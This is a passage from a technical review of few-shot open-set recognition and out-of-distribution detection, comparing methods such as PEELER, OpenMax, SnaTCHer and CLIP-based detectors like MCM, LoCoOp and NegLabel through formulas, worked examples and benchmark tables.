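$$L = \sum_{\text{known}} -\log p_y(x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{unseen}} \sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x)$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the unseen queries. The first part is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is the negative entropy of the probabilities, which is lowest when they are all equal. At test time, PEELER rejects a query if its highest probability is too low.

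Entropic open-set training has the same aim but uses the same negative classes throughout. In PEELER, a class may be known in one episode and unseen in the next, so the network has to compare each query with the labelled examples instead of learning weak features for certain classes.

A weakness of PEELER's loss is that the network learns little from the unseen queries it most confidently assigns to a known class. Suppose there are three known classes and an unseen query gets a probability of 0.999 for one of them. A small decrease in the top logit then reduces PEELER's loss at a rate of only about 0.008 per unit, compared with 0.67 for the entropic open-set loss.

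PEELER also replaces Euclidean distance with a Mahalanobis distance that has a separate weight $a_{kj}$ for every class $k$ and feature $j$:

$$d_k(x) = \sum_j a_{kj}\,\bigl(h_j(x) - \mu_{kj}\bigr)^2$$

With weights of 4 and 0.25, for example, a deviation of 1 counts sixteen times as much in the first feature as in the second. A second network predicts the weights from each labelled example, and PEELER averages these predictions within the class. This method avoids the degenerate covariance matrix of an ordinary Mahalanobis detector and works even with one example, because the second network has learned from the training classes how features tend to vary.

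Liu and colleagues tested these changes on 600 five-way tasks from miniImageNet. The table gives AUROC, with margins of error of about 0.6 points with one example per class and 0.7 with five.

| Method | 1 example | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 58.94 | 66.00 |
| Euclidean distance, unseen classes in training | 60.94 | 67.92 |
| Learned distance | 58.66 | 66.50 |
| Learned distance with OpenMax | 58.92 | 67.54 |
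| Learned distance with Neal and colleagues' generated unknowns | 52.20 | 53.25 |
| PEELER (learned distance, unseen classes in training) | 61.66 | 69.85 |

With one example, OpenMax raised the score of the learned distance by 0.26 points, less than half the margin of error. With five examples, it added 1.04 points, and the two error ranges still overlap slightly. If the margins are 95% intervals and the two results are independent, a difference of about 0.95 points would be significant, so this gain is barely significant. PEELER's gains over the learned distance, 3.00 and 3.35 points, are much clearer.

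Most of PEELER's improvement comes from including unseen classes in training. The learned distance made no clear difference on its own, but it added 0.7 and 1.9 points when training included unseen classes. Liu and colleagues did not report OpenMax on the full PEELER network, so their comparison doesn't show whether the two would work well together.

Liu and colleagues also tried ten-way tasks with one example per class. Accuracy fell from 58% to 42%, as expected with twice as many classes, but AUROC rose from 61.7% to 75.0%. This is surprising, since an unknown picture has more chances to lie near a prototype when there are ten of them. They attribute the rise to the greater diversity of the known classes. Varying the number of unknown classes from one to ten made little difference.

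In a more practical test, PEELER used one to three labelled frames of a video to find the frames in which an object was missing. It compared each frame with a single prototype and rejected the frame if the distance exceeded a threshold. With one labelled frame, it misclassified an average of 5.9 frames per category, compared with 11.1 for an earlier method that also needed an example of an irrelevant frame.

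### PEELER with many examples

Liu and colleagues applied the same training to ordinary open-set recognition. With plenty of examples, the network learns the prototypes directly as parameters. In each episode, they treat a few of the known classes as unseen, such as two of the six on CIFAR-10.

| Known classes and network | Maximum softmax | OpenMax | Prototypes, Euclidean distance | PEELER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
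| 6 from CIFAR-10, small network | 67.7 | 69.5 | 74.6 | 77.2 |
| 6 from CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 78.9 | 79.0 | 82.9 | 84.0 |
| 64 from miniImageNet, ResNet-18 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 80.6 | 82.1 |

The prototype classifier accounts for most of the gain over softmax. OpenMax's lead on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.1 with the better network. Vaze and colleagues later reached 93.6% on this kind of CIFAR-10 test by training longer and using the maximum logit, so a high score did not require prototypes or simulated unknowns.

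### OpenMax with negative logits

Liu and colleagues applied OpenMax to the prototype classifier's logits, which are negative distances and so never above zero. When logits are negative, OpenMax raises the scores of classes that the input fits poorly and lowers the score for "unknown".

In an invented example with three known classes, a typical member of class A lies at distances of 1, 9 and 9 from the prototypes, so its logits are (−1, −9, −9). These are also the mean activations of class A. An unfamiliar input lies at distances of 6, 9 and 9. The rank weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the Weibull settings are the same as in the first worked example for OpenMax.

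| | Typical input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Original logits | −1, −9, −9 | −6, −9, −9 |
| Softmax probability of A | 0.999 | 0.91 |
| $F$ for A | 0 | almost 1 |
| Revised logits | −1, −6, −9 | −2, −6, −9 |
| Logit of "unknown" | −3 | −7 |
| OpenMax probability of A | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| OpenMax probability of "unknown" | 0.12 | 0.007 |

Softmax ranks the two inputs correctly, but OpenMax reverses their order and gives the typical input the higher probability of being unknown. If $F$ were 0 for all three classes, meaning that the input fit all of them, the unknown logit would be 0. This is higher than every known logit, so OpenMax would reject the input.

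Liu and colleagues' AUROC did not fall when they added OpenMax, so a complete reversal probably didn't happen in their experiment. They may have shifted the logits to make them positive, which leaves softmax unchanged, or used $F$ in another way. They say only that they applied OpenMax to the negative distances, and they don't explain how they fitted a Weibull distribution with one example per class, when the only distance to the mean is zero.

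### Fitting the tail when classes are small

Jeong, Choi and Kim (2021), in *Few-shot Open-set Recognition by Transformation Consistency*, fitted the Weibull models over the training episodes and reused them on the test tasks. This provides enough distances even for one-shot tasks. But those distances come from the training classes, so the reused models can't account for one new class varying more than another. The original OpenMax fitted each class separately to account for such differences.

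Another approach is to adjust the tail size to each class. Qiu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *VAEMax*, used OpenMax to detect unknown network attacks and set the tail size to 5% of the class's examples, with a minimum of ten:

$$\eta_c = \max(0.05\,n_c,\; 10)$$

A class with 8,000 recorded connections gets a tail of 400. The minimum tail size applies only to classes with fewer than 200 examples, and the smallest class in their main experiment had 1,808. The minimum did apply in a further test on one-sixteenth of that data, where the two smallest classes had about 113 and 199 examples. The share of unknown attacks the full system recognised fell from 42% to 19% on that dataset, but many other things changed with the smaller sample, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the tail size.

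A minimum of ten tail points per class is impossible with only five examples per class. Pooling all 25 distances from a five-way task would provide enough points, but it would assume that every class has the same spread, and the tail would include 40% of the examples.

Qiu and colleagues also had to reduce the amount that OpenMax subtracts from each logit, because otherwise it labelled every connection an unknown attack. Their version revises the logits of all the known classes, so the contributions of the lower-ranked classes can add up to a large unknown logit, as in the earlier ten-class example. They follow OpenMax with a second detector that reconstructs each input and rejects it if the error is too large. Removing OpenMax lowered the share of unknown attacks recognised from 42% to 18% on one dataset but left it at 66% on the other.

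### Plain distance and SnaTCHer

Jeong and colleagues tested OpenMax on miniImageNet and tieredImageNet, a larger set of 608 classes. In the table, the first and third methods use the same kind of prototype classifier and differ only in the score. Jeong and colleagues report the distance score only for tieredImageNet.

| Method | miniImageNet, 1 example | miniImageNet, 5 examples | tieredImageNet, 1 example | tieredImageNet, 5 examples |
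|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 51.8 | 60.4 | 60.7 | 65.0 |
| OpenMax | 62.6 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 65.5 |
| Distance to nearest prototype | – | – | 72.4 | 79.2 |
| PEELER, retrained | 60.6 | 67.4 | 65.2 | 73.3 |
| SnaTCHer | 68.3 | 77.4 | 74.3 | 82.0 |

OpenMax beat the highest-probability baseline by almost 11 points in the first column and by 2 in the second, but showed no measurable gain on tieredImageNet. The large gain is hard to reconcile with the 0.26-point gain Liu and colleagues reported on the same dataset. It is partly due to the weak baseline, which scored barely above chance. On miniImageNet, OpenMax also did no better with five examples per class than with one, while every other method Jeong and colleagues tested there gained 6 to 9 points.

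Scoring images by their distance to the nearest prototype outperformed OpenMax by 12 and 14 points on tieredImageNet. This score is equivalent to the maximum logit because the logits are negative distances. Unlike the highest probability, it reflects how far an image is from all the classes.

Jeong and colleagues' own method, SnaTCHer, measures how much the set of prototypes changes when the query takes the place of one of them. It works in four steps:

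1. Find the class $c$ whose prototype is closest to the query.
2. Replace that prototype with the query's features, so that the set $P$ becomes $P^q$.
3. Pass both sets through a function $T$ that adjusts each prototype in light of the others.
4. Add up how far the prototypes have moved, and reject the query if the sum exceeds a threshold:

$$s(q) = \sum_{k} d\bigl(T(P^q)_k,\; T(P)_k\bigr)$$

A pug's features lie close to the pug prototype, so the swap should change little. Swapping in a beagle's features should change the set more, and through $T$ the swap also moves the prototypes of the other classes. If $T$ leaves the prototypes unchanged, the swap alters only one of them, and $s(q)$ is the distance from the query to its nearest prototype. Jeong and colleagues' results for this case are identical to those for plain distance.

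The version of SnaTCHer in the table uses self-attention for $T$, which adjusts each prototype using all the others. It beat the highest probability by 14 and 17 points on tieredImageNet, but plain distance alone accounts for 12 and 14 of those points. SnaTCHer needs no simulated unknowns in training, which Jeong and colleagues consider its main advantage. They found that methods like PEELER depend heavily on which classes serve as unknowns during training.

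The gap between the two PEELER results indicates how much implementations vary. Jeong and colleagues' retrained version classified known inputs more accurately than the original on miniImageNet (81% against 75% with five examples) but scored 2.5 points lower on AUROC. This AUROC difference is more than twice the gain Liu and colleagues found from adding OpenMax.

### Synthetic unknowns

Other methods create examples of unknown classes for each task. *OOD-MAML* (Jeong and Kim, 2020) builds on model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which learns initial network weights that can adapt to a new task in one or a few training steps. Along with these weights, OOD-MAML learns a few fake images to serve as unknowns, and it treats each known class as a separate yes-or-no problem.

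For the class "pug", OOD-MAML first adapts the network to accept the labelled pugs and reject the fake images. It then changes the fake images so that the adapted network is more likely to misclassify them, which moves them closer to the pugs. A second training step, with both the original and the altered fakes, tightens the boundary around the pugs. OOD-MAML rejects a query as unknown if the network rejects it for every known class.

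Jeong and Kim compared it with ODIN and other detectors on five-way, five-shot tasks, but not with OpenMax. Using training tasks, they chose a threshold that accepted 95% of known inputs, then applied it to new tasks. Half of their test queries were known and half unknown, so overall detection accuracy is the average of the share of known inputs accepted and the share of unknown inputs rejected. The table's last column can be worked out from this relationship.

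| Dataset | Detection accuracy | Unknown inputs rejected | Known inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 97.1% | 99.2% | 95% |
| CIFAR-FS | 67.5% | 54.9% | 80% |
| miniImageNet | 62.1% | 67.7% | 56% |

The threshold worked on handwritten characters, but on miniImageNet it accepted only 56% of known inputs instead of the intended 95%. OOD-MAML's rejection rate on miniImageNet was far higher than the 18% for ODIN with a prototype classifier, but ODIN accepted more known inputs, about 91% by the same calculation. Detection accuracy is therefore the fairer comparison, and OOD-MAML scored 62.1% to ODIN's 54.9%.

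*Few-shot Open-set Recognition Using Background as Unknowns* (Song, Zhang and Lin, 2022) uses the backgrounds of labelled images as stand-ins for unknown classes. The method finds and masks the regions that contribute most to the predicted class, repeating this several times to catch parts of the object it missed. It then adds one or more extra classes to the classifier and trains them on features from what remains, which is mostly background.

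Adding background classes and related changes raised AUROC over Song and colleagues' own prototype baseline by 1.2 to 2.7 points on miniImageNet and tieredImageNet. On bird species, with both networks trained on birds, AUROC rose from 68.4% to 75.9% with one example per class and from 75.1% to 83.7% with five. Song and colleagues also report a lead of more than 11 points over SnaTCHer on birds, but Jeong and colleagues obtained the SnaTCHer figures with a network trained on tieredImageNet.

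More recently, *Hyperbolic Dual Feature Augmentation for Open-Environment* proposed constructing unknown classes from pairs of known ones. The method takes the difference between two classes' feature distributions, adjusts it with meta-learned networks, and adds the result to one of the two classes. Five known classes yield ten synthetic classes, one per pair. These reserve space around the known classes, but a real unknown may still fall somewhere that no combination of the five would produce.

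### Fine-tuning on the new task

Fine-tuning the whole network on the labelled examples works well for ordinary few-shot classification, but it can do badly at rejecting queries from unknown classes. In *Unlocking Transfer Learning for Open-World Few-Shot Recognition* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a network fine-tuned on the known classes alone, with five examples each, classified 84.2% of known queries correctly but reached an AUROC of only 69.1% for rejection.

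OAL-OFL first uses episodes with unseen classes to learn a prototype for "unknown" that is shared across tasks, which alone gave an AUROC of 80.9% with five examples per class. It then fine-tunes the network on the new task for 300 steps, using images from the original training classes as negatives, which raised AUROC to 83.1%. The variety of these negatives matters, since drawing them from only one training class gave 79.6%, below the score before fine-tuning. A lighter version, which repeatedly treats some of the task's own classes as unknown instead of using outside images, reached 81.1%.

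The table compares these results with OpenMax and three other methods, whose scores Xue and colleagues collected. MRM learns a radius around each class and is combined here with SnaTCHer. ATT-G generates a prototype for unknowns from the task's labelled examples. GEL compares a query with the known classes both as a whole and pixel by pixel.

| Method | miniImageNet, 1 example | miniImageNet, 5 examples | tieredImageNet, 1 example | tieredImageNet, 5 examples |
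|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 62.6 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 65.5 |
| Background as unknowns | 71.4 | 78.2 | 75.4 | 82.8 |
| MRM with SnaTCHer | 71.2 | 80.4 | 75.6 | 83.0 |
| ATT-G | 72.4 | 79.9 | 73.4 | 81.6 |
| GEL | 73.7 | 82.3 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| OAL-OFL | 73.9 | 83.1 | 75.9 | 83.4 |

OpenMax trails every later method by at least 8 points. The OpenMax row comes from Jeong and colleagues, and Song and colleagues report the same figures. The evidence on OpenMax in these few-shot tasks therefore comes from two experiments, one by Liu and colleagues and one by Jeong and colleagues. Neither group fitted OpenMax's tail to enough examples of the classes it had to recognise.

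Progress among the newer methods has been slow. Kim and colleagues say performance had stalled since GEL in 2023. With one example per class, OAL-OFL and GEL are effectively tied. On tieredImageNet, OAL-OFL is only about 4 points ahead of the plain distance score from 2021.

### Tests with more classes, other unknowns and a threshold

Nearly all of these comparisons use five known classes, five unknown classes from the same dataset, and AUROC to measure rejection. They therefore test only near unknowns. A practical task may have far more classes and also needs a fixed threshold.

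Jeong and colleagues tested SnaTCHer networks trained on tieredImageNet, varying which dataset the known and unknown classes came from. With known classes from tieredImageNet and birds as unknowns, the best version reached 85.0% with one example per class and 91.8% with five, about 10 points more than when the unknowns also came from tieredImageNet. They conclude that unknowns from a different dataset are easier to detect. But when birds were the known classes, the same network scored 64.5% and 70.6% on unknowns from tieredImageNet, slightly less than on unknown birds (65.1% and 72.0%). Unknowns from another dataset were easier to reject only when the known classes resembled the network's training data.

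Shi, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested *ProtoConNet* on a much larger task, with 374 known classes, four pictures of each, and 29 kinds of car as unknowns. ProtoConNet passes the pictures it rejects to CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, which tries to name them. Shi and colleagues measure only the share of pictures that get the right label. Adding ProtoConNet to an image model called BEiT raised this share from 47% to 72% on the test that included cars. CLIP reached 71% without any training on the task, so much of the gain probably comes from CLIP's ability to name the cars, and the result is weak evidence of how well ProtoConNet detects unknowns.

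*Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) reports both AUROC and error rates at a fixed acceptance level. The task is to identify individual dwarf statues that look nearly identical, with a median of four photographs each. A statue counts as unknown when all its photographs have been removed from the reference set. A query's score is its similarity to the closest remaining photograph, computed with a large pretrained model's features.

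| Pretrained model | AUROC | Unknown statues accepted when 90% of known ones are |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 92.6% | 21.6% |
| DINOv2 | 89.6% | 38.3% |
| CLIP | 80.6% | 67.4% |

An AUROC of 92.6% would be the highest in every column of the few-shot tables above, but the system would still give a wrong name to more than one in five unknown statues. Setting the threshold on the margin between matches instead of the similarity itself lowers this to about one in thirteen. The similarity to the fifth-closest photograph did much worse, with an AUROC of 63.7%, because a typical statue has only four photographs and the fifth match usually shows a different statue.

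## Few-shot detection with pretrained vision-language models

Meta-learned methods learn each class from a few labelled images. CLIP, which was trained on captioned images from the web, can also use the name of the class. In a common test with 1,000 known classes, CLIP rejects unknown inputs fairly well without any labelled images, and adding a few per class usually helps a little. But most of the unknowns in that test are plainly different from the known classes, and results drop sharply on unknowns that resemble the known classes.

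### Comparing a picture with class names

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and phrases into vectors in the same space. To classify a picture, the user writes a prompt for each known class, such as "a photo of a pug". CLIP then chooses the class whose prompt vector has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's vector.

*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) turned these similarities into a rejection score, maximum concept matching (MCM). If $h(x)$ is the vector of a picture and $t_c$ the vector of the prompt for class $c$,

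$$s_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{\cos(h(x),\,t_c)/T}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(h(x),\,t_j)/T}}$$

This is the maximum softmax score with cosine similarities as logits. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly small differences between the similarities affect the score, and changing it can change which inputs rank higher. In the invented example below, the known classes are pugs, bulldogs and cars.

| Picture | Similarity to "pug" | "bulldog" | "car" | Score, $T = 1$ | Score, $T = 0.01$ |
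|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pug | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.351 | 0.73 |
| Unknown animal | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.342 | 0.96 |

At the low temperature, the pug scores below the unknown animal because the pug also resembles a bulldog. At $T = 1$, the setting Li and colleagues give for MCM, the score mostly reflects how far the best class's similarity exceeds the average over all classes, so a close runner-up lowers it less.

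On a difficult task with similar classes, MCM beat a common baseline that used only image features by 13.1 points of AUROC.

### What a name adds to a few pictures

Five pictures of pugs could be examples of the class "pug", "dog" or "pet", and the class name specifies which. The prompt vector can also serve as the centre of the class. Because it does not depend on the labelled pictures, they do not tend to lie closer to it than new pictures of the class do.

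A class name still doesn't determine where to set the threshold, and some names are ambiguous ("crane" can mean a bird or a machine). A prompt vector may also be a poor centre for a class's pictures. *GP-Adapter* (Saito, Ogata and Hiroi, 2026) plots CLIP's vectors and shows that pictures and prompts form separate clusters in their shared space.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that no choice of wording can remove this gap. They prove that the ideal centre of a class is a combination of picture vectors, so a prompt vector with any part outside the space spanned by the pictures cannot match it. If the part inside that space has length $\ell$, the squared distance between the prompt vector and the ideal centre is at least $2(1 - \ell)$, or 0.2 for $\ell = 0.9$.

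This proof probably explains little about the gap in practice. The vectors in the version of CLIP they mainly used have 512 dimensions, so 512 pictures with linearly independent vectors span the whole space, and the lower limit falls to zero. A large test set almost certainly contains that many. Hu and colleagues' experiments are better evidence, because adjusting the class vectors to fit pictures improved detection.

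### Learning the prompt

CoOp uses labelled pictures to improve the prompt. It replaces the words "a photo of a" with a short series of vectors, often 16, and leaves the class name in place. Training adjusts these vectors so that CLIP classifies the labelled pictures correctly, while both of CLIP's encoders stay fixed. All classes share the vectors, so the pictures of every class help to train them.

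CoOp has no examples of anything it should reject. *LoCoOp* (2023) takes such examples from the labelled pictures themselves, in four steps:

1. Take CLIP's separate vectors for the small patches of a labelled picture, which in Li and colleagues' version form a 14 by 14 grid.
2. Compare each patch with the prompts of all the known classes and rank the classes by similarity.
3. Treat a patch as a stand-in unknown if the labelled class is not among the top $K$. Li and colleagues use $K = 200$ for 1,000 classes.
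4. Train the prompt vectors to classify the whole picture correctly and to give every class the same probability on the stand-in patches.

In a photograph of a pug on a lawn, "pug" might rank 600th for a patch of grass, so that patch becomes an unknown. With $J$ as the set of such patches $x_j$ and $y$ as the correct class, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \frac{\lambda}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J}\sum_c p_c(x_j)\log p_c(x_j)$$

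PEELER uses the same kind of second term for its unseen queries. Li and colleagues print a similar loss but omit the minus sign from its second part, so minimising it as printed would make the probabilities less even.

Learning to ignore the background has mixed effects on accuracy. With one picture per class, LoCoOp classifies known inputs better than CoOp (67.6% against 66.2% in Li and colleagues' tests). The *LoCoOp* paper attributes this to the many patches that even a single picture supplies. With 16 pictures, LoCoOp does slightly worse (71.4% against 72.1%), perhaps because it learns to ignore background that can help identify a class, such as the grass around a dog.

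At test time, LoCoOp can use MCM or an extended score, GL-MCM, which adds the highest class probability that any single patch reaches. In results collected in *TTL* (Ye, Liao and colleagues, 2026), LoCoOp raised AUROC compared with the original CLIP under GL-MCM by 7 points on pictures of textures, less than 2 on two sets of scenes, and only 0.1 on a set of plant photographs. This makes sense if the stand-in patches are mostly grass, walls and sky, which look more like textures than like an unfamiliar species.

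### Negative prompts

AMCN, the method in *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection*, represents unknown classes with text prompts instead of image patches. It learns prompts for the known classes and 100 negative prompts. Fifty of the negative prompts contain class names from other datasets, and AMCN learns only the words around each name. In the other 50, it learns the name as well. Training makes the labelled images more similar to the prompts for their own class and less similar to the negative prompts.

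The outside names contribute a lot to AMCN's results. With one picture per class and textures as the unknowns, removing the prompts that use fixed outside names lowered AUROC from 89.9% to 85.7%. These names give AMCN information about possible unknowns that LoCoOp lacks.

AMCN also gives each class its own threshold, calculated from the mean and standard deviation of the scores of that class's examples. This resembles OpenMax's separate Weibull fit for each class and has the same difficulty with small samples. The printed formula for the standard deviation divides by $K - 1$, which is zero with one example, so the one-shot results must use some other rule.

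### Staying close to the original model

Li and colleagues found that training on a few pictures can damage CLIP's existing ability to reject unknowns. Their method, GOOD, adds a penalty to LoCoOp for every difference between the trained model's logits and those of the original CLIP. If $u$ is the original model's confidence in its top class, the loss for a picture is

$$(1 - u)\,L_{\text{LoCoOp}} + \lambda u\,L_{\text{difference}}$$

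The penalty dominates when the original model is confident, so the trained model has to copy it, but can learn more from the labelled pictures when the original model is unsure.

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Similarity*, keep the original model and use it alongside the adapted one. Their method, MM-Log, adds the original picture vector $z_0$ to an adapted one $z_a$, does the same for the prompt vectors $t_0$ and $t_a$, and compares the sums:

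$$(z_0 + z_a)\cdot(t_0 + t_a) = z_0 \cdot t_0 + z_0 \cdot t_a + z_a \cdot t_0 + z_a \cdot t_a$$

On the common ImageNet test, the original pair alone reached an AUROC of 90.7% and the adapted pair 89.7%. Adding the two pairs gave 90.0%, but using all four terms gave 95.7%. Tamang and colleagues attribute this gain to the fact that an input that fools the adapted model must also match the original one to score high. This can't fully explain the gain, because adding the original pair to the adapted one imposes a similar requirement but raised AUROC by only 0.3 points over the adapted pair alone.

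### Gaussian-process uncertainty

GP-Adapter leaves CLIP unchanged and stores the vectors of the labelled pictures. For each class, it uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The target value is 1 at every labelled picture of the class. With a single labelled picture at distance $d$ from the input, the prediction and its variance are

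$$\mu = e^{-d^2/2\theta^2}, \qquad v = 1 - \mu^2$$

where $\theta$ sets how quickly the influence of a picture fades. With $\theta = 0.5$, an input at a distance of 0.5 gets a prediction of 0.61 and a variance of 0.63. At a distance of 1, these become 0.14 and 0.98.

GP-Adapter combines this with a similar model for the prompts, which gets 85% of the weight. It then multiplies the highest class probability by

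$$1 + \frac{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} + v_{\min}}$$

where $v_{\max}$ and $v_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest variances across the classes. A known input lies close to the examples of one class and far from the rest, so its variances differ widely. If they range from 0.30 to 0.98, the factor is 1.53. An unknown input is far from every class, and a range of 0.90 to 0.98 gives a factor of only 1.04.

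GP-Adapter needs no gradient-based training, but it still has to choose $\theta$, which it does by checking how well each value fits the labelled images of a class. With one image, every value fits equally well, because a single point contains no information about spread. Saito and colleagues found that GP-Adapter performed about as well as MCM with one, two or four images per class and only began to beat it consistently with eight.

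### Outside names and unlabelled test pictures

Some of the best detectors use no labelled pictures. NegLabel compares each input with the known class names and with 10,000 negative names from sources such as the WordNet dictionary, chosen for being unlike all the known classes. Its score is the share of the total probability that goes to known names:

$$s_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{known}} e^{\cos(h(x),\,t_c)/T}}{\sum_{\text{known and negative}} e^{\cos(h(x),\,t_c)/T}}$$

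Hu and colleagues start from NegLabel and adjust the class vectors as test images arrive. An image with a NegLabel score of at least 0.95 updates the vectors of the known classes, one with a score of 0.05 or less updates the negative vectors, and one with a score in between updates neither. TTL, by Ye and colleagues, also learns from the test images, but it learns its own negative prompts instead of using names from an outside source.

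These two methods can adapt to the same unknown inputs used to test them. This is reasonable for a system that processes a steady stream of images, but it does not help with the first unknown input, and a detector that has to judge a single image cannot adapt this way.

### How much the labelled pictures add

Most of these studies test the same medium-sized version of CLIP, with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known classes and unknowns drawn from four other collections (plants, two sets of scenes, and textures). The table gives averages over the four collections, calculated from the separate results where available because several papers report averages that don't match their own results.

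| Method | Labelled pictures per class | Other information | AUROC | False positives at 95% true positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0 | none | 90.8 | 42.8 |
| GL-MCM | 0 | none | 90.9 | 35.0 |
| NegLabel | 0 | outside names | 94.2 | 25.4 |
| TTL | 0 | test pictures | 97.3 | 12.5 |
| Hu and colleagues | 0 | outside names, test pictures | 97.8 | 12.8 |
| CoOp | 1 | none | 90.0 | 44.8 |
| LoCoOp with MCM | 1 | none | 91.5 | 40.2 |
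| GOOD with GL-MCM | 1 | none | 92.0 | 31.2 |
| AMCN | 1 | outside names | 93.4 | 28.5 |
| AMCN | 8 | outside names | 95.0 | 28.0 |
| CoOp | 16 | none | 91.6 | 37.2 |
| LoCoOp with MCM | 16 | none | 92.7 | 34.0 |
| LoCoOp with GL-MCM | 16 | none | 93.5 | 28.7 |
| GOOD with GL-MCM | 16 | none | 92.9 | 28.8 |
| GP-Adapter | 16 | none | 92.2 | 36.0 |
| GP-Adapter with LoCoOp | 16 | none | 93.6 | 30.2 |
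| MM-Log | few | none | 95.7 | 18.5 |

Training on one labelled picture per class improves detection very little. With MCM scoring, one-shot LoCoOp had an AUROC 0.8 points higher than the original CLIP, while one-shot CoOp did slightly worse than CLIP. With sixteen pictures per class, LoCoOp's AUROC was 1.9 points higher than CLIP's, and its false-positive rate was 34.0%, compared with 42.8% for CLIP.

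The best LoCoOp result, a false-positive rate of 28.7%, is 14 percentage points lower than plain MCM's. More than half of that improvement comes from switching to GL-MCM, which requires no labelled images. NegLabel's 10,000 names from outside the known classes also helped more than LoCoOp's 16,000 labelled images.

MM-Log is the best of the methods that use only labelled images, with an AUROC about 5 points above that of the original CLIP. But its advantage does not grow steadily with the number of images per class. When Tamang and colleagues varied that number from 1 to 32, detection was strongest at 1 and 16, while accuracy on known classes kept rising.

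Small gaps in the table mean little. Li and colleagues report a one-shot AUROC of 91.1% for LoCoOp with GL-MCM, a point below GOOD, but LoCoOp's four separate results average 92.1%, which matches GOOD. GOOD's one-shot false-positive rate is still 3 points lower. NegPrompt, another method that learns negative prompts, reaches an AUROC of 94.8% in Hu and colleagues' comparison but only 90.6% in Li and colleagues' 16-shot test.

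The benefit also depends on the model and the number of classes. With an older CLIP image encoder, Saito and colleagues found that training LoCoOp on 16 images per class raised AUROC by only 0.6 points and left the false-positive rate unchanged. With 100 known classes instead of 1,000, LoCoOp cut the false-positive rate from 33% to 16%.

### Fine-tuning an image-only model

In *Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem without text. They started from an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, and compared four ways of adapting it. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, while linear probing trains only a new final layer. Adapter tuning trains small modules inside a fixed network, and visual prompt tuning trains vectors that the network processes along with the image.

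The table gives the AUROC of the maximum softmax score. The unknowns for ImageNet are the four collections from the previous table. For CIFAR-100 they come from TinyImageNet, which makes them near unknowns.

| Adaptation | ImageNet, 2 per class | 16 per class | All | CIFAR-100, 2 per class | 16 per class | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 72.4 | 84.7 | 85.7 | 58.4 | 73.9 | 80.0 |
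| Linear probing | 86.8 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 64.5 | 74.7 | 79.3 |
| Adapters | 85.3 | 89.3 | 88.0 | 67.9 | 78.1 | 79.9 |
| Visual prompts | 86.7 | 89.3 | 89.1 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 72.8 |

With two training images per class, full fine-tuning did worst on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, trailing by 13 to 14 points on ImageNet. With all the training images, the gap on ImageNet shrank and full fine-tuning came first on CIFAR-100. Dong and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning on a few images overwrites general knowledge the network needs to reject unknown inputs. As evidence, they found that detecting unknown inputs by their distance to the nearest labelled images sometimes worked better with the pretrained features than with the fully fine-tuned ones.

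Their remedy is to concatenate the two sets of features and train a new final layer on the result. After full fine-tuning on two images per ImageNet class, this raised the average AUROC of six scores from 73.6% to 81.1%. Linear probing, which leaves the original features unchanged, averaged 87.1% on the same task, so concatenation closed about half of the gap between full fine-tuning and linear probing.

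### Near unknowns

The usual four collections are mostly far unknowns, and some are almost solved. Hu and colleagues, for example, reach an AUROC of 99.9% on the plant collection. They also tested their method on OpenOOD's near and far groups for ImageNet. The last two rows of the table below show the earlier OpenOOD results for an ordinary network trained on all of ImageNet's labelled pictures.

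| Method | Near unknowns | Far unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with MCM | 60.1 | 84.8 |
| CLIP with NegLabel | 75.2 | 94.9 |
| Hu and colleagues | 85.8 | 97.7 |
| Ordinary network with maximum softmax | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Ordinary network with OpenMax | 74.8 | 89.3 |

On near unknowns, MCM scores about 15 points below OpenMax on the ordinary network. NegLabel roughly matches OpenMax on near unknowns and is well ahead on far unknowns. Because NegLabel chooses negative names that differ from all the known classes, it is unlikely to have a suitable name for an unfamiliar breed of terrier. Hu and colleagues' method does far better on near unknowns, but it still accepts 53% of them when it accepts 95% of known inputs.

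Few-shot training can make near unknowns harder to reject. In Li and colleagues' tests, LoCoOp scored 63.2% and 69.2% on the two datasets of near unknowns, compared with 64.4% and 74.1% for the original CLIP. GOOD matched the original CLIP to two decimal places on both, so training on labelled images did not worsen its detection of near unknowns but evidently did almost nothing to improve it.

Tamang and colleagues obtained a milder result for LoCoOp. On three datasets that they class as near, its AUROC averaged 82.0%, compared with 82.2% for the original CLIP and 89.1% for MM-Log. On NINCO, the only one of the three that OpenOOD's current version also treats as near, MM-Log raised AUROC from 74.0% to 83.4% but still accepted 59% of the unknown images at the usual threshold.

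### Classes that pretraining already covered

CLIP was trained on images from the web, which very likely include beagles, sunflowers, kitchens and most other things in these tests. An "unknown" class here is one whose name is missing from the list of prompts, and CLIP may recognize it as well as it recognizes the listed classes. The known classes very likely appeared in the training images too, which is why CLIP can classify them from their names alone.

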